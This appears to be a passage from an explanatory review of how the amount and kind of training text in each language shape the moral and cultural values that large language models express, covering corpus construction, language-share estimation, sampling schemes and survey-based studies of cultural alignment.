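# How the amount and kind of training text in each language shape the values a language model expresses in it

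## What is claimed and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of existing text, that writes by predicting piece by piece what is likely to come next. The best-known models work in dozens of languages, and people ask them moral, social and political questions in all of these. The answers often differ between languages. One proposed cause is the amount and kind of training text the developers had in each language.

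*Claude's values across models and languages*, a July 2026 study by Anthropic, measured the values expressed by Claude, the company's family of chat models. The researchers sampled 309,815 real conversations in which the user had asked for something with no single right answer, taken in equal parts from three Claude models and from the 20 languages most common on Claude's website. Claude then marked each of 339 values, such as encouragement, accuracy or harm reduction, as present or absent in the replies. Because some values tend to appear together, the researchers could reduce the list to four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigour.

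Claude leaned furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked, used polite language and affirmed people's ideas. In English and Russian it leaned towards rigour, challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, may therefore form different impressions of how good it is.

The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users themselves expressed, so differences in what Hindi and Russian speakers ask about should not account for much of the gap. The labelling is weaker because, as The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out, the labels came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study. If it took Hindi courtesies for warmth more readily than Russian ones, that alone would produce part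 of the pattern. Anthropic checked the labels by hand and on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but does not rule out some bias of this kind. The Decoder also notes that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments.

"Expressed values" here means the moral, social and political positions that a model's answers take in a given language. This does not require Claude to hold values as a person does. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) similarly defines the values of an AI system as behavioural traits that show in its output, and denies that such systems have beliefs like those of humans. Warmth and rigour are borderline cases because they are closer to manners than to positions on divorce or on a government, and findings about manners may not apply to positions, or vice versa.

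### How text gets into a model

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common English word is usually one token, while a word in a language with little text on the web may break into several. The amount of training text in a language can therefore look quite different when counted in tokens than when counted in documents or bytes.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, most of it from the web. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token (in some older models, a token the trainers have hidden), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable. This happens an enormous number of times, and nobody marks which passages are right. If most of the Tagalog sentences about divorce in the training text condemn it, the model becomes more likely than not to condemn divorce when it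 continues a Tagalog sentence about it.

Supervised fine-tuning turns the text predictor into a model that answers requests. Developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers, using far less text than in pretraining.

In preference tuning, the model produces two answers to a request, a person or another model judges which is better, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. The judge may follow written principles, as in Anthropic's "Constitutional AI". Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, observes that specific groups of people write such principles and that the resulting model may carry their cultural perspective. Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning are both part of post-training, which is all the training after pretraining.

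### Three parts of the hypothesis

The best-known part of the hypothesis concerns the training data share, the fraction of all training tokens that are in a given language. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) gave an early statement of it in *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* Multilingual models learn from a very uneven mixture of languages, and the group suspected that this could cause two problems. A model might impose moral judgments learned from high-resource languages, which have plenty of text, on low-resource ones. Or its judgments in a language with too little text might be random.

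Their first experiment was inconclusive. XLM-R, a multilingual model from 2020, gave nearly the same moral scores in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. But that version of the model had been trained further on translated sentences so that it would represent a sentence and its translation similarly, and the agreement may reflect little more than this extra training.

Later that year Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, retrained XLM-R without matching sentences to their translations and compared it with a single-language model for each of the five languages. They put verbs into questions such as "Should I [verb]?" and computed a score for each verb, from about −1 (bad) to 1 (good), from the model's internal representation of the questions. German and English scores correlated at 0.95 within XLM-R and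 at 0.89 between the separate models, while Chinese and English scores correlated at 0.94 and 0.91. Hämmerl and colleagues thought the higher correlations within XLM-R might be due to interference from English. Arabic and Czech, the two languages with the least text in XLM-R, correlated with each other less within it (0.78) than between the separate models (0.89).

These numbers slightly support both suspicions, that English norms spread to other languages and that scarce training text produces noise, but the gaps are small. All five languages are fairly well supplied with text, so the experiment barely tested the low-resource languages that had worried the group most.

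A language's share of the training data may also explain differences between developers' models. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* suggests this explanation for YandexGPT, which works only in Russian and English. Because there are so few languages, Russian texts make up more of the training data and may influence the ideology of the model's answers more strongly. The paper adds that a model's region of origin also affects its moderation policies, and that outsiders can hardly separate these influences in a closed model.

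Within-language composition is how the text of one language divides among sources and genres. Suppose that two languages each supply 1% of the training tokens, but the text in one is mostly news and the text in the other is mostly scripture. We would still expect the model to answer questions about religion differently in the two languages. Anthropic raises this possibility for Claude, giving the example that professional writing may be overrepresented in some languages. A state that controls the press can change the composition of a language's text without changing its share much.

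The remaining part is how many of the example answers and preference judgments used in post-training are in each language. Anthropic suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data. In an earlier study of Claude's values, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not be certain the model would stick to the values it preferred.

This reasoning predicts nearly the opposite of what Hämmerl's group feared. If a model borrows its norms for a small language from English, its answers in that language should resemble its English ones. If the developer's value training works poorly in the small language, the answers should move away from the English ones. Both could happen in the same model at different stages. The Claude results loosely fit the second account, since Russian, which has far more text on the web than Hindi, is also the language in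 which answers lean towards rigour, as they do in English. But the results fit a difference in conversational manners just as well, and Anthropic says it does not yet know which properties of the training data are responsible.

### The measures

Most studies take their questions from surveys of people. One source is the World Values Survey, which an international network of researchers has run in waves since 1981. The 2017 to 2020 wave covered 57 countries and included questions on religion, trust, migration, ethics and politics. Many studies instead use Hofstede's Values Survey Module, a 24-item questionnaire that grew out of research on IBM employees. In one item, respondents rate on a five-point scale how important it is to have sufficient time for their personal or home life. Researchers translate the item, give it to the model in each language and compare the model's answers.

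The option a model chooses depends on more than its values. In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) asked six chat models Hofstede's survey questions in English and Chinese. The answers differed between the languages, but they also shifted when only the order of the options changed. Llama2-13b gave unrecognisable replies 24% of the time when it had to answer in Chinese, so the researchers let it and a smaller model from the same family answer the Chinese questions in English. They counted any reply they still could not recognise as the neutral middle option. This rule makes a model that is bad at a language appear to have moderate opinions in it. Models tend to be bad at languages in which they have had little training text, so an effect of a language's share of the training data on competence can be mistaken for an effect on values.

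Users also hardly ever ask a chat model survey questions, so Pourdavood gave 55 items from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet in two forms, as direct questions and as requests for advice in everyday situations.

Fill-in-the-blank probes suit models that do not converse. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, turned the item about home life into the sentence "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___" and compared the probabilities of two words in the blank:

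score = log P(important) − log P(unimportant)

A positive score means that the model assigns a higher probability to "important" than to the other word in the pair. The method avoids the quirks of multiple-choice questions and directly measures what the model learned in pretraining. But the score depends on the two words used, and a translated pair may differ in frequency or tone for reasons unrelated to home life.

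Stereotype tests work similarly. The tester writes two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women are bad drivers" and "Men are bad drivers" (an invented example), and checks which one the model assigns a higher probability. If the model consistently favors the stereotyped version across many pairs, the tester counts this as bias. Probability is an imperfect measure of bias, since a sentence can be common in the training text because people often quote it to reject it.

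For political questions, comparing whole answers is often more informative. In a paired judgment, a judge reads two answers to the same question, such as "Is China an autocracy?", and picks the one more favourable to the government. Waight, Yang and colleagues use this method in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026) to compare answers to Chinese and English prompts, and they trace the differences to state-controlled news in the training text. In one test, nine research assistants judged unlabelled pairs, with both answers translated into the same language. In other tests, the judge was a language model. If the prompt language made no difference, the answers from each language would win about half the comparisons. A win rate shows only which answers are more favourable, so a rate of 80% is possible even if both answers in a pair flatter the government or both criticise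 it. The method also does not survey Chinese speakers, so it cannot show whether either answer is close to what they think.

### Different answers and closer answers

Studies of this subject examine two outcomes and do not always distinguish between them. One is whether a model's answers change with the language. The other is survey match, or how close the answers are to those of a surveyed population.

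A model's answers can come to differ between languages without moving closer to the views of each language's speakers. In an invented example, a survey asks how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Speakers of a small language average 3 and English speakers average 7. A model trained almost entirely on English text answers 7 in both languages. Its developer then adds a great deal of text in the small language, most of it from web forums popular with young people in the capital, and the model's answer in that language rises to 9. The added text has created a two-point difference between the languages, but it has also increased the gap between the model's answer and the speakers' own average from 4 points to 6.

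Conversely, if the developer had tuned the model to answer 5 in every language, the distance between its answers and those of the small language's speakers would have shrunk to 2 points, even though the model's answers would not have differed between languages.

Arora and colleagues score survey match with a rank correlation, which measures only whether the model puts the countries in the right order. A high correlation therefore does not show that the model's answers are close to the survey averages. For example, if speakers of three languages average 3, 5 and 7 and the model answers 7.5, 8 and 8.5, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, although the model misses the first group by 4.5 points.

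Researchers who tested for both outcomes have mostly found that a model's expressed values differ between languages but correspond little to those of each language's speakers. Arora and colleagues probed three models in 13 languages, chosen because each is spoken mainly in one country or region, and found differences between languages that matched the surveys only weakly. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) tested the two outcomes separately, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The preferences of the several models tested varied with the language and deviated from human ones, sometimes very strongly. Exceptions include a correlation for GPT-4o on a single Hofstede dimension in high-resource languages.

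*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) is the broadest of these tests, covering ten models, 63 survey items and 11 languages. Changing the prompt language changed the answers, but the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Explicitly telling a model to answer from the perspective of a given country improved the match with that country's survey results more than prompting in its language did, and doing both was no better than giving the instruction in English. The models had evidently learned something about what people in those countries think, but prompting in the local language elicited it poorly. A shortage of text about a population's views therefore cannot fully explain the mismatch.

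## How a language's share of the training text is set

A language's share of the training data starts as its share of the text crawled from the web. Developers then change that share several times before the data mixture is finished, sometimes on purpose and sometimes as a side effect of cleaning the text.

### From the crawl to a corpus

A web crawl is a large collection of pages that a program has fetched by following links. Common Crawl publishes the best-known one in regular snapshots. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe turning 96 of these snapshots, from the summer of 2013 to April 2024, into a public corpus of about 5 billion documents in more than a thousand languages. They discarded pages from a blocklist of adult sites and extracted the text from the rest. About 40% of the documents were in English and went into a companion corpus, leaving 60% for all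 other languages. A language that people write mostly in private messages, or hardly write at all, is nearly absent from the crawl.

A classifier, a small program trained for this one task, then labels each document's language and gives a confidence score. If the classifier has no label for a language, the pipeline either loses the documents in that language or files them under another. Penedo and colleagues used a classifier that covers 1,880 languages, whereas several older corpora relied on one that covers 176.

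Pipelines discard documents whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Earlier corpora used the same threshold for every language, such as 0.5 or 0.7. Classifiers are less confident about a language with a close relative, so a high threshold can remove a lot of genuine text in that language. Penedo and colleagues trained separate models on text selected at different thresholds and found that the Arabic and Russian models did best with thresholds above 0.8, but the Swahili models did best at around 0.3. Even this low threshold removed almost 65% of the documents labelled as Swahili. They therefore set each language's threshold one standard deviation below its median score, with a floor of 0.3 and a ceiling of 0.9.

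A small language's corpus can also fill up with mislabelled text from a much larger language that resembles it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crawl holds 1,000,000 pages in the large language and 1,000 in the small one. A classifier that mislabels 0.5% of the large language's pages as the small language adds 5,000 wrong pages to the small language's corpus. If it also recognises 950 of the 1,000 genuine pages, 84% of that corpus is in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues report real cases above 90%. In roughly a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the words typical of the language. For these languages, the researchers kept only documents that contained such words or whose web address pointed to the language. In a manual check of three smaller languages, this filter raised the proportion of correct documents by almost 30% in some cases.

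Deduplication removes near-copies by grouping similar documents and keeping one from each group. Its effect on model quality varied between languages, with no clear relation to how much text a language had. Penedo and colleagues also recorded each group's size and later used it to repeat some of the surviving documents up to ten times. In French, their quality filters removed the most text among documents with no copies and among those with the most copies, so documents with a moderate number of copies were repeated the most. Text found on a handful of websites can therefore count for more in training than text that appeared once.

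Filtering removes documents that look like spam, menus or gibberish. Typical rules concern repeated words, average word length and the proportion of lines that end in punctuation. Rules written for English work badly for other languages, since Chinese words have fewer characters on average and German words have more. Penedo and colleagues instead set many of their limits using each language's Wikipedia, where one exists. But some Wikipedias contain so much English that English words appeared in the lists of common words for those languages.

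The group chose its filtering rules by training small models on the filtered text and testing their reading comprehension, general knowledge and reasoning. It acknowledges that these tests do not measure bias or diversity. A rule that removes forum posts and keeps official announcements could raise the scores while shifting the opinions in the corpus, without the tests detecting it.

The finished corpus covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. Only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer. In 70% of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

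Developers who use such a corpus often select from it again. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the open multilingual model of that name, describes keeping the best 10% or 33% of documents in 20 large languages, including German, Japanese and Arabic, and sampling at random in all the others. This lowers the share of the large languages, but it also changes the kind of text each language contributes, since the German text, for example, was selected for quality and the Korean text was not.

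### Documents, bytes and tokens

A language's share also depends on the unit of measurement. *Apertus* reports that Russian makes up 13.3% of the documents in FineWeb2 and Chinese 12.7%. Measured in bytes, however, the dataset has nearly three times as much Russian as Chinese. This is partly because a Cyrillic letter usually takes up two bytes, while Chinese needs few characters to write a word.

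*TokEval* (2026), a study of tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, used text in 30 languages from FineWeb2 for its test models. A language's share of the bytes depended on both its sampling weight and the average length of its documents, which distorted the mixture. Russian made up 54.2% of the multilingual bytes, compared with 32.9% of the bytes for the same 30 languages in FineWeb2, and Chinese made up 3.9%, compared with 11.8%.

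Tokens are the most relevant unit for training, but Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, point out that the same sentence may need several times as many tokens in a language with little text. If a language needs three tokens for every one in English, a 3% share of the tokens holds only about as much content as a 1% share in English. Website counts are an even worse measure of what a model learns from, since one site may have a single page and another a million.

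### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI filtered the training text of GPT-2, its 2019 model, to keep only English, though about 10 megabytes of French remained. It included more languages in the training text for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that English made up 93% of the training data by word count. *Beyond English* (2025) gives a more exact 92.64%, but as a percentage of tokens. Units can get mixed up in this way when one paper repeats another's figures. French was the second most common language in GPT-3's data at 1.8%, and Chinese made up about 0.1%.

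Meta published a similar breakdown for Llama 2 in 2023, which *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) reproduces. English made up 89.70% of the training text, and 8.38% was of "unknown" language, partly because it included programming code. Without the unknown part, English accounts for 97.9%. No other language reached 0.2%, and the order of the small ones does not follow the number of speakers. Swedish had 0.15%, while Chinese, Spanish and Russian had 0.13% each. Arabic, Hindi, Turkish, Persian and five other languages that are common on the web do not appear in the breakdown, so each had at most 0.005%.

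Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, conclude from such figures that Chinese and Hindi were low-resource languages in the training data of these models, although both have a great deal of digital text worldwide.

Both breakdowns are now several years old, and developers have mostly stopped publishing comparable ones. According to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), non-English text makes up about 8% of Llama 3's training data, but the language distribution is unknown for Mistral's models, and OpenAI has not published it for GPT-4. European law may eventually lead developers to disclose more. The AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public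 Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for these summaries.

### Estimating the shares from outside

When a developer doesn't disclose these shares, researchers have to infer them from what it does release. One source of evidence is the tokenizer, which usually builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of symbols. The order of the merges gives clues to the text the tokenizer was built from. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used these clues to estimate that non-English text made up 39.0% of the data for GPT-4o but only 3.2% for GPT-3.5.

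These estimates describe the text used to train the tokenizer, which may have a different mix of languages from the text used to train the model. For example, Bergmanis and colleagues trained their tokenizer on text in which English made up less than 5% of the bytes, then trained their model on text in which English made up about 20% of the tokens.

Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimate each language's share of a model's pretraining text from the model's own output. They give a pretrained model only the marker that opens a new text, generate 100,000 passages of 1,000 tokens each, and run a language classifier over the passages. If 2% of the passages are in Japanese, they estimate that about 2% of the pretraining text was Japanese. They reason that a model trained to predict text will, when nothing constrains it, produce languages roughly in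 proportion to their share of its training text.

They checked the method on Llama 2, whose true language shares are public. The Kendall rank correlation between estimated and published shares was 0.77 for the version with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and 0.80 for the 13-billion version. This statistic measures how often the two lists rank a pair of languages in the same order. Ignoring ties, 0.80 means that they agree on 90% of pairs.

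Like any rank correlation, this one is better evidence for the order of the languages than for their percentages. The correlation was somewhat lower in other tests, at 0.71 for OLMo, an open English-centred model, and 0.61 and 0.63 for two Japanese models. One comparison gives the percentages some support, since Takase and Honda estimate that 7.7% of Llama 3.1's training text was not in English, close to the 8% reported for Llama 3.

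The table below gives their estimates for recent open models, in percent. The first row is for a sample of Common Crawl, and Llama 2 has no row because its shares come from Meta.

| | English | Chinese | Japanese | Russian | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 77.7 | 16.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
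| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japan) | 63.4 | 0.1 | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sarashina 2.2 (Japan) | 73.7 | 2.0 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

English makes up a much larger share of every model's training text than of the web, even for the models from China and Japan. Most of these models have one favoured second language, and the other languages share the small remainder. In Qwen 3, English and Chinese together account for more than 96%. Russian is the second most common language in the web crawl, yet it does not exceed 1.3% in any of the models. A study that estimates a language's share of training data from its presence on the web would therefore greatly overestimate Russian's share.

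The method also works less well on fine-tuned models. The correlation for Llama 2 fell to about 0.6 after fine-tuning, so Takase and Honda apply it only to models that have not been fine-tuned. Developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT do not release versions without fine-tuning, and the share of each language in these models' training text remains unknown.

### Share and amount

A small share of a very large body of training text can still be a lot of text. Takase and Honda estimate that Llama 3.1 was trained on 274 billion Japanese tokens, only 1.8% of the total. The Japanese share is about 20 times higher for LLM-jp's models, but the largest of them was trained on an estimated 911 billion Japanese tokens, only about three times as many. Sarashina 2.2 has a lower Japanese share than LLM-jp-3 but more than twice as many Japanese tokens, at 2,339 billion.

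The amount of training text in a language and its share of the total may affect expressed values in different ways. The amount limits how much a model can learn about what speakers of the language believe and how they argue. The share affects how strongly text in other languages competes for the model's limited capacity, and so perhaps how far English norms carry over into the model's responses in that language.

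Takase and Honda found some evidence that the amount of training text in a language matters for cultural knowledge. They compared models' scores on Japanese benchmarks, including quizzes about Japan, with the computation each developer had used to train on Japanese text, calculated as model size times the number of Japanese tokens. Scores rose with the logarithm of this quantity, so each doubling brought a similar gain. The fit was moderate (R² = 0.57), as expected when different groups build models in different ways. A model that can answer quizzes about Japan may still not answer moral questions as Japanese people do.

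### Raising a small language's share

Once the corpora are ready, the developers decide how often to draw from each. If they draw in proportion to size, a small language almost vanishes. A common remedy is to raise each language's natural share to a power α between 0 and 1 and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

q_i = p_i^α / Σ_j p_j^α

Here p_i is language i's share of the available text and q_i is its share in training. The sum runs over all the languages.

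If three languages have corpora of 900, 90 and 10 units, their natural shares are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. With α = 0.5, the formula takes the square roots of these shares, which are about 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1 and add up to 1.349. Dividing each root by that sum gives training shares of about 70%, 22% and 7%, so the smallest language's share grows more than sevenfold.

Raising the smallest corpus's share of the training text does not add text to that corpus. In a training run of 1,000 units, about 74 must come from this corpus of 10, so the model goes through it about 7.4 times. The model trains on only 78% of the largest corpus. The table gives each language's training share and the number of passes through its corpus for three values of α.

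| | 900 units | 90 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 90%, 1 pass | 9%, 1 pass | 1%, 1 pass |
| α = 0.5 | 70%, 0.8 passes | 22%, 2.5 passes | 7%, 7.4 passes |
| α = 0 | 33%, 0.4 passes | 33%, 3.7 passes | 33%, 33 passes |

Raising a small language's share in this way therefore repeats the sources it already has. Suppose that 6 of the 10 units come from a single religious publisher. With α = 0.5, that publisher supplies about 44 of the 74 units. It still accounts for 60% of the small language's text, but its share of all the training text rises from 0.6% to 4.4%. The model trains on more text in the language, but the added text contains no new opinions. Adding 64 units of newly collected text would produce the same share but could have a quite different effect on expressed values, so researchers who vary a language's share need to state which method they used.

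### A deliberately equal mixture

The Latvian company Tilde set the language shares for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages, with small languages in mind. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that earlier European models limited the share of English without doing much for smaller languages. EuroLLM, for instance, gave about 50% of its data to English, 27% to German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and 14% to six large languages such as Chinese and Russian. All the other European languages together received 9%.

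The group first repeated text in the smaller languages, but no more than 2.5 times. Earlier research had found a growing risk that a model memorises its training text word for word at three to four repetitions, and they wanted to stay below that. Under this cap, the smallest corpus in the example above could supply 25 units out of 1,000, compared with the 74 that the formula gives. Repetition raised Latvian from 9.8 to 22.9 billion tokens and Estonian from 15.4 to 26.1 billion. English, which they did not repeat, had 397.4 billion tokens, about 17 times as many as Latvian, down from about 41 times before the repetition.

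Because repetition alone could not equalise the languages' shares, Bergmanis and colleagues also varied those shares during training, which ran over 2 trillion tokens in three phases. They sampled languages uniformly for the first 7.5%. For the next 67.5%, they let the proportions follow the available text more closely so that the model could train on the large English, German and French corpora, and then they returned to uniform sampling for the last 25%. They had also adjusted the tokenizer so that the same content took a similar number of tokens in each of the 17 languages they cared about most, which meant that equal token counts would represent roughly equal content.

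The two "uniform" phases can only approximate equal shares. They comprise 650 billion tokens, so dividing them equally among 34 languages would give each about 19 billion. Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia, had only 0.03 billion even after repetition, and Irish had 0.6 billion. Equal shares are feasible for languages like Estonian, but no sampling schedule can provide them for languages with so little text.

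The results were good for the languages in the middle. Professional editors found less than one error per 100 words in TildeOpen's Latvian, compared with three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. The models differ in more than their sampling, so the curriculum may not explain all of the difference. TildeOpen was weaker than Gemma 2 on tests of factual knowledge. Bergmanis and colleagues also removed about 5% of the Russian documents to exclude propaganda, which changed the composition of the Russian text. Their evaluation covered language quality, comprehension, knowledge and translation, but not moral or political values.

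## Whether more text in a language brings answers closer to its speakers' values

Several research groups have asked finished models survey questions in multiple languages and checked whether the models' answers are closer to those of the language's speakers when the language has more training text.

### Websites and error rates in 21 languages

The most direct comparison comes from Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*. They chose 94 questions from the World Values Survey and 21 pairs of a country and a language, such as Kenya and Swahili, covering 29,590 respondents. GPT-4o received each question in the wording of that country's questionnaire, with an instruction to respond as a citizen of the country would. The researchers averaged three runs and compared the result with the survey average:

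relative difference = |model answer − survey average| / survey average

A model's answer counts as an error if it differs from the survey average by 50% or more of that average. If the average is 4 on a ten-point scale, answers of 2 and 6 are both errors because each is off by 2, which is half of 4. A pair's error rate is the percentage of questions with errors.

GPT-4o's training mixture is secret, so the researchers used each language's share of websites as a proxy for training text. The shares run from 49.7% for English down to 0.0001% for Hausa and Shona. The researchers took the logarithm of the share, which assumes that every tenfold increase in it lowers the error rate by the same number of percentage points.

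The logarithm of web presence accounted for 44% of the variance in GPT-4o's error rates and 72% in the older GPT-4-turbo's. The error rate was more than five times as high for the lowest-resource languages as for the highest-resource ones. The 44% describes how error rates differ between countries, not the share of what GPT-4o can express about a country's values that comes from web text in its language. It is also imprecise because it rests on only 21 data points, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 72%.

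Kazemi and colleagues think the link between the amount of text in a language and accuracy weakened because OpenAI relied less on scraped web text for GPT-4o. The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages was indeed 10 percentage points smaller in GPT-4o than in its predecessor. But it narrowed partly because GPT-4o made more errors in high-resource languages, particularly in English for the United States, and those errors also weaken the link.

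### Problems with the inference

Whether the rule counts an answer as an error depends on how the survey numbers its scale. If the average is 2 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the model answers 3, the relative difference is 50%, which counts as an error. If the same scale were numbered in reverse, the average would be 9 and the model's answer 8, a difference of 11%. The rule is also more lenient when the average is high, because no answer on a ten-point scale can exceed an average above about 6.7 by 50%.

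This could affect the comparison between countries. The survey's ethics questions ask how justifiable various acts are, with 1 meaning never. In a country where most people reject these acts, the averages are close to 1 or 2, and a model's answer counts as an error if it is a single point too permissive. Low-resource languages had clearly higher error rates on three topics (ethics, security and political culture), while most other topics showed little difference.

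Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that the 50% threshold is arbitrary and report results for others. The relation grew stronger as the threshold rose to about 60%, then weakened. With a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o had high error rates for nearly all languages, and web presence explained less of the difference between them. The finding therefore concerns large errors.

A more basic problem is that the prompt names the country. The error rates measure how well GPT-4o can imitate a Nigerian when told to, not what values it expresses to someone who writes in Hausa without mentioning a country. A model can also learn what Nigerians believe from English newspapers and academic papers, so the number of Hausa websites is a poor measure of the amount of relevant text.

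Hindi and Swahili were outliers among the low-resource languages. The researchers suggest this is because English is widely used in India and Kenya. If they are right, the model learned about these countries partly through transfer from English, and the amount of Hindi and Swahili text mattered less than was assumed in the regression.

The researchers dropped Mandarin. They had a good reason, because the Chinese questionnaire lacked 18 of the questions, but they also argued that spam, censorship and state media made Chinese web text unsuitable for studying values. They kept Vietnamese and Farsi, although the governments of Vietnam and Iran also control much of what people publish. In an earlier analysis with a different error rule, Mandarin and Indonesian had the highest error rates of the high-resource languages. When a language has plenty of text but its answers match the survey poorly,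 that is evidence that the kind of text matters, so leaving Mandarin out makes the remaining data look more favourable to an effect of amount.

The correlation fell when the researchers removed English, Spanish and Portuguese. This runs against the hypothesis, which should work best for languages spoken mainly in one country, since nearly all their text comes from the society surveyed. The three removed languages are among those with the most text, and cutting off one end of a range tends to lower a correlation, but the remaining languages still differ in web presence by a factor of up to 54,000.

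Kazemi and colleagues call the benefit to shared languages a spillover. Peru, which represents Spanish in the study, benefits from Spanish text written elsewhere. Text from Madrid or Mexico City seems unlikely to teach a model the values of Peruvians in particular, but it could easily help the model understand the questions. If it does, part of the correlation reflects comprehension.

### Arabic training and Egyptian answers

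In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on different amounts of Arabic. This comes closer to showing what happens when a particular model gets more text in a language, which a web-wide correlation cannot show. They predicted that, at a fixed model size, a higher proportion of text from a culture would bring answers closer to survey responses from that culture.

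Three of the four models have 13 billion parameters. Llama 2 Chat was trained mostly on English, AceGPT is a version of it trained further on Arabic and English, and mT0-XXL was trained on a more even mixture of languages. The fourth model, GPT-3.5, is larger and was trained mainly on English.

The researchers picked 303 Egyptians from the World Values Survey and matched each with an American of the same sex, age, class, education and marital status. They described one of these people to the model and asked it to answer 30 questions as that person, in English and in Arabic. Each question had four phrasings, and the model answered each phrasing five times, with the most common reply counting as its answer.

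On questions with ordered options, the model earned partial credit for an answer close to the respondent's. For example, if the respondent chose the second of five options and the model chose the third, the score was 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The researchers left out questions on which the Egyptian and the matched American agreed, because these could not show which of the two the model resembled. The table gives the average scores, with 100 as a perfect match.

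| | Egyptians, asked in English | Egyptians, asked in Arabic | Americans, asked in English | Americans, asked in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| AceGPT | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

The comparison between Llama 2 and AceGPT is the most informative because AceGPT was built from Llama 2. When asked in Arabic, AceGPT matched the Egyptians almost 5 points better than Llama 2 did. When asked in English, it did slightly worse on this measure but better on a stricter one that counts only exact matches. The prediction holds reasonably well here, but AceGPT is a chat model with its own post-training, which may have contributed as much as the Arabic text.

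AceGPT's match with the Americans fell by much more, about 9 points in English and 11 in Arabic. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the model lost some knowledge of American culture. Some of the drop may be noise, since AceGPT's answers changed more often than Llama 2's when the researchers rephrased a question, and inconsistent answers match any population less well. Even after the Arabic training, AceGPT's answers remained closer to the Americans' than to the Egyptians' in both languages.

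The prediction failed for mT0-XXL. Its more balanced training should have given it an advantage over Llama 2 on the Egyptian survey, but it had the lowest Egyptian score of the four models when averaged over both prompt languages. It also matched Americans better in Arabic than in English. When the researchers put back the questions on which the matched pairs agreed, it matched Egyptians slightly better in English than in Arabic. They attribute the weak results to the "curse of multilinguality", in which training on many languages leaves less of a model's limited capacity for each. This is plausible, but it implies that giving a language a larger share of the training text may not help if the model has too little capacity.

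The most direct test of the prediction would have compared a 13-billion-parameter Arabic model with an English one of the same size. That test did not take place because the Arabic-only models available at the time could not follow the instructions well enough to answer.

Changing the prompt also improved the match, without any extra Arabic text. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 in English to reason about the person's social background, values and experience before answering, its match with the Egyptians rose from 48.3 to 51.0. This gain was nearly as large as the one from switching from English to Arabic.

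### Language ability and survey match

More training text in a language usually makes a model better at that language. If how closely the model's answers match speakers' survey responses depends on the same text, that match should improve too. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in *Multilingual != Multicultural* for English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, using Google's Gemma models, the OLMo models and successive OpenAI models.

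The researchers told a model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down their replies, rather than asking for its own opinion. The prompt did not name a country. Another model labelled each reply as for, against or neutral, and the score was the share of non-neutral replies that were in favour. For example, seven replies for, one against and two neutral give a score of 7/8. The researchers then computed a rank correlation between the model's scores and the corresponding survey fractions across many topics.

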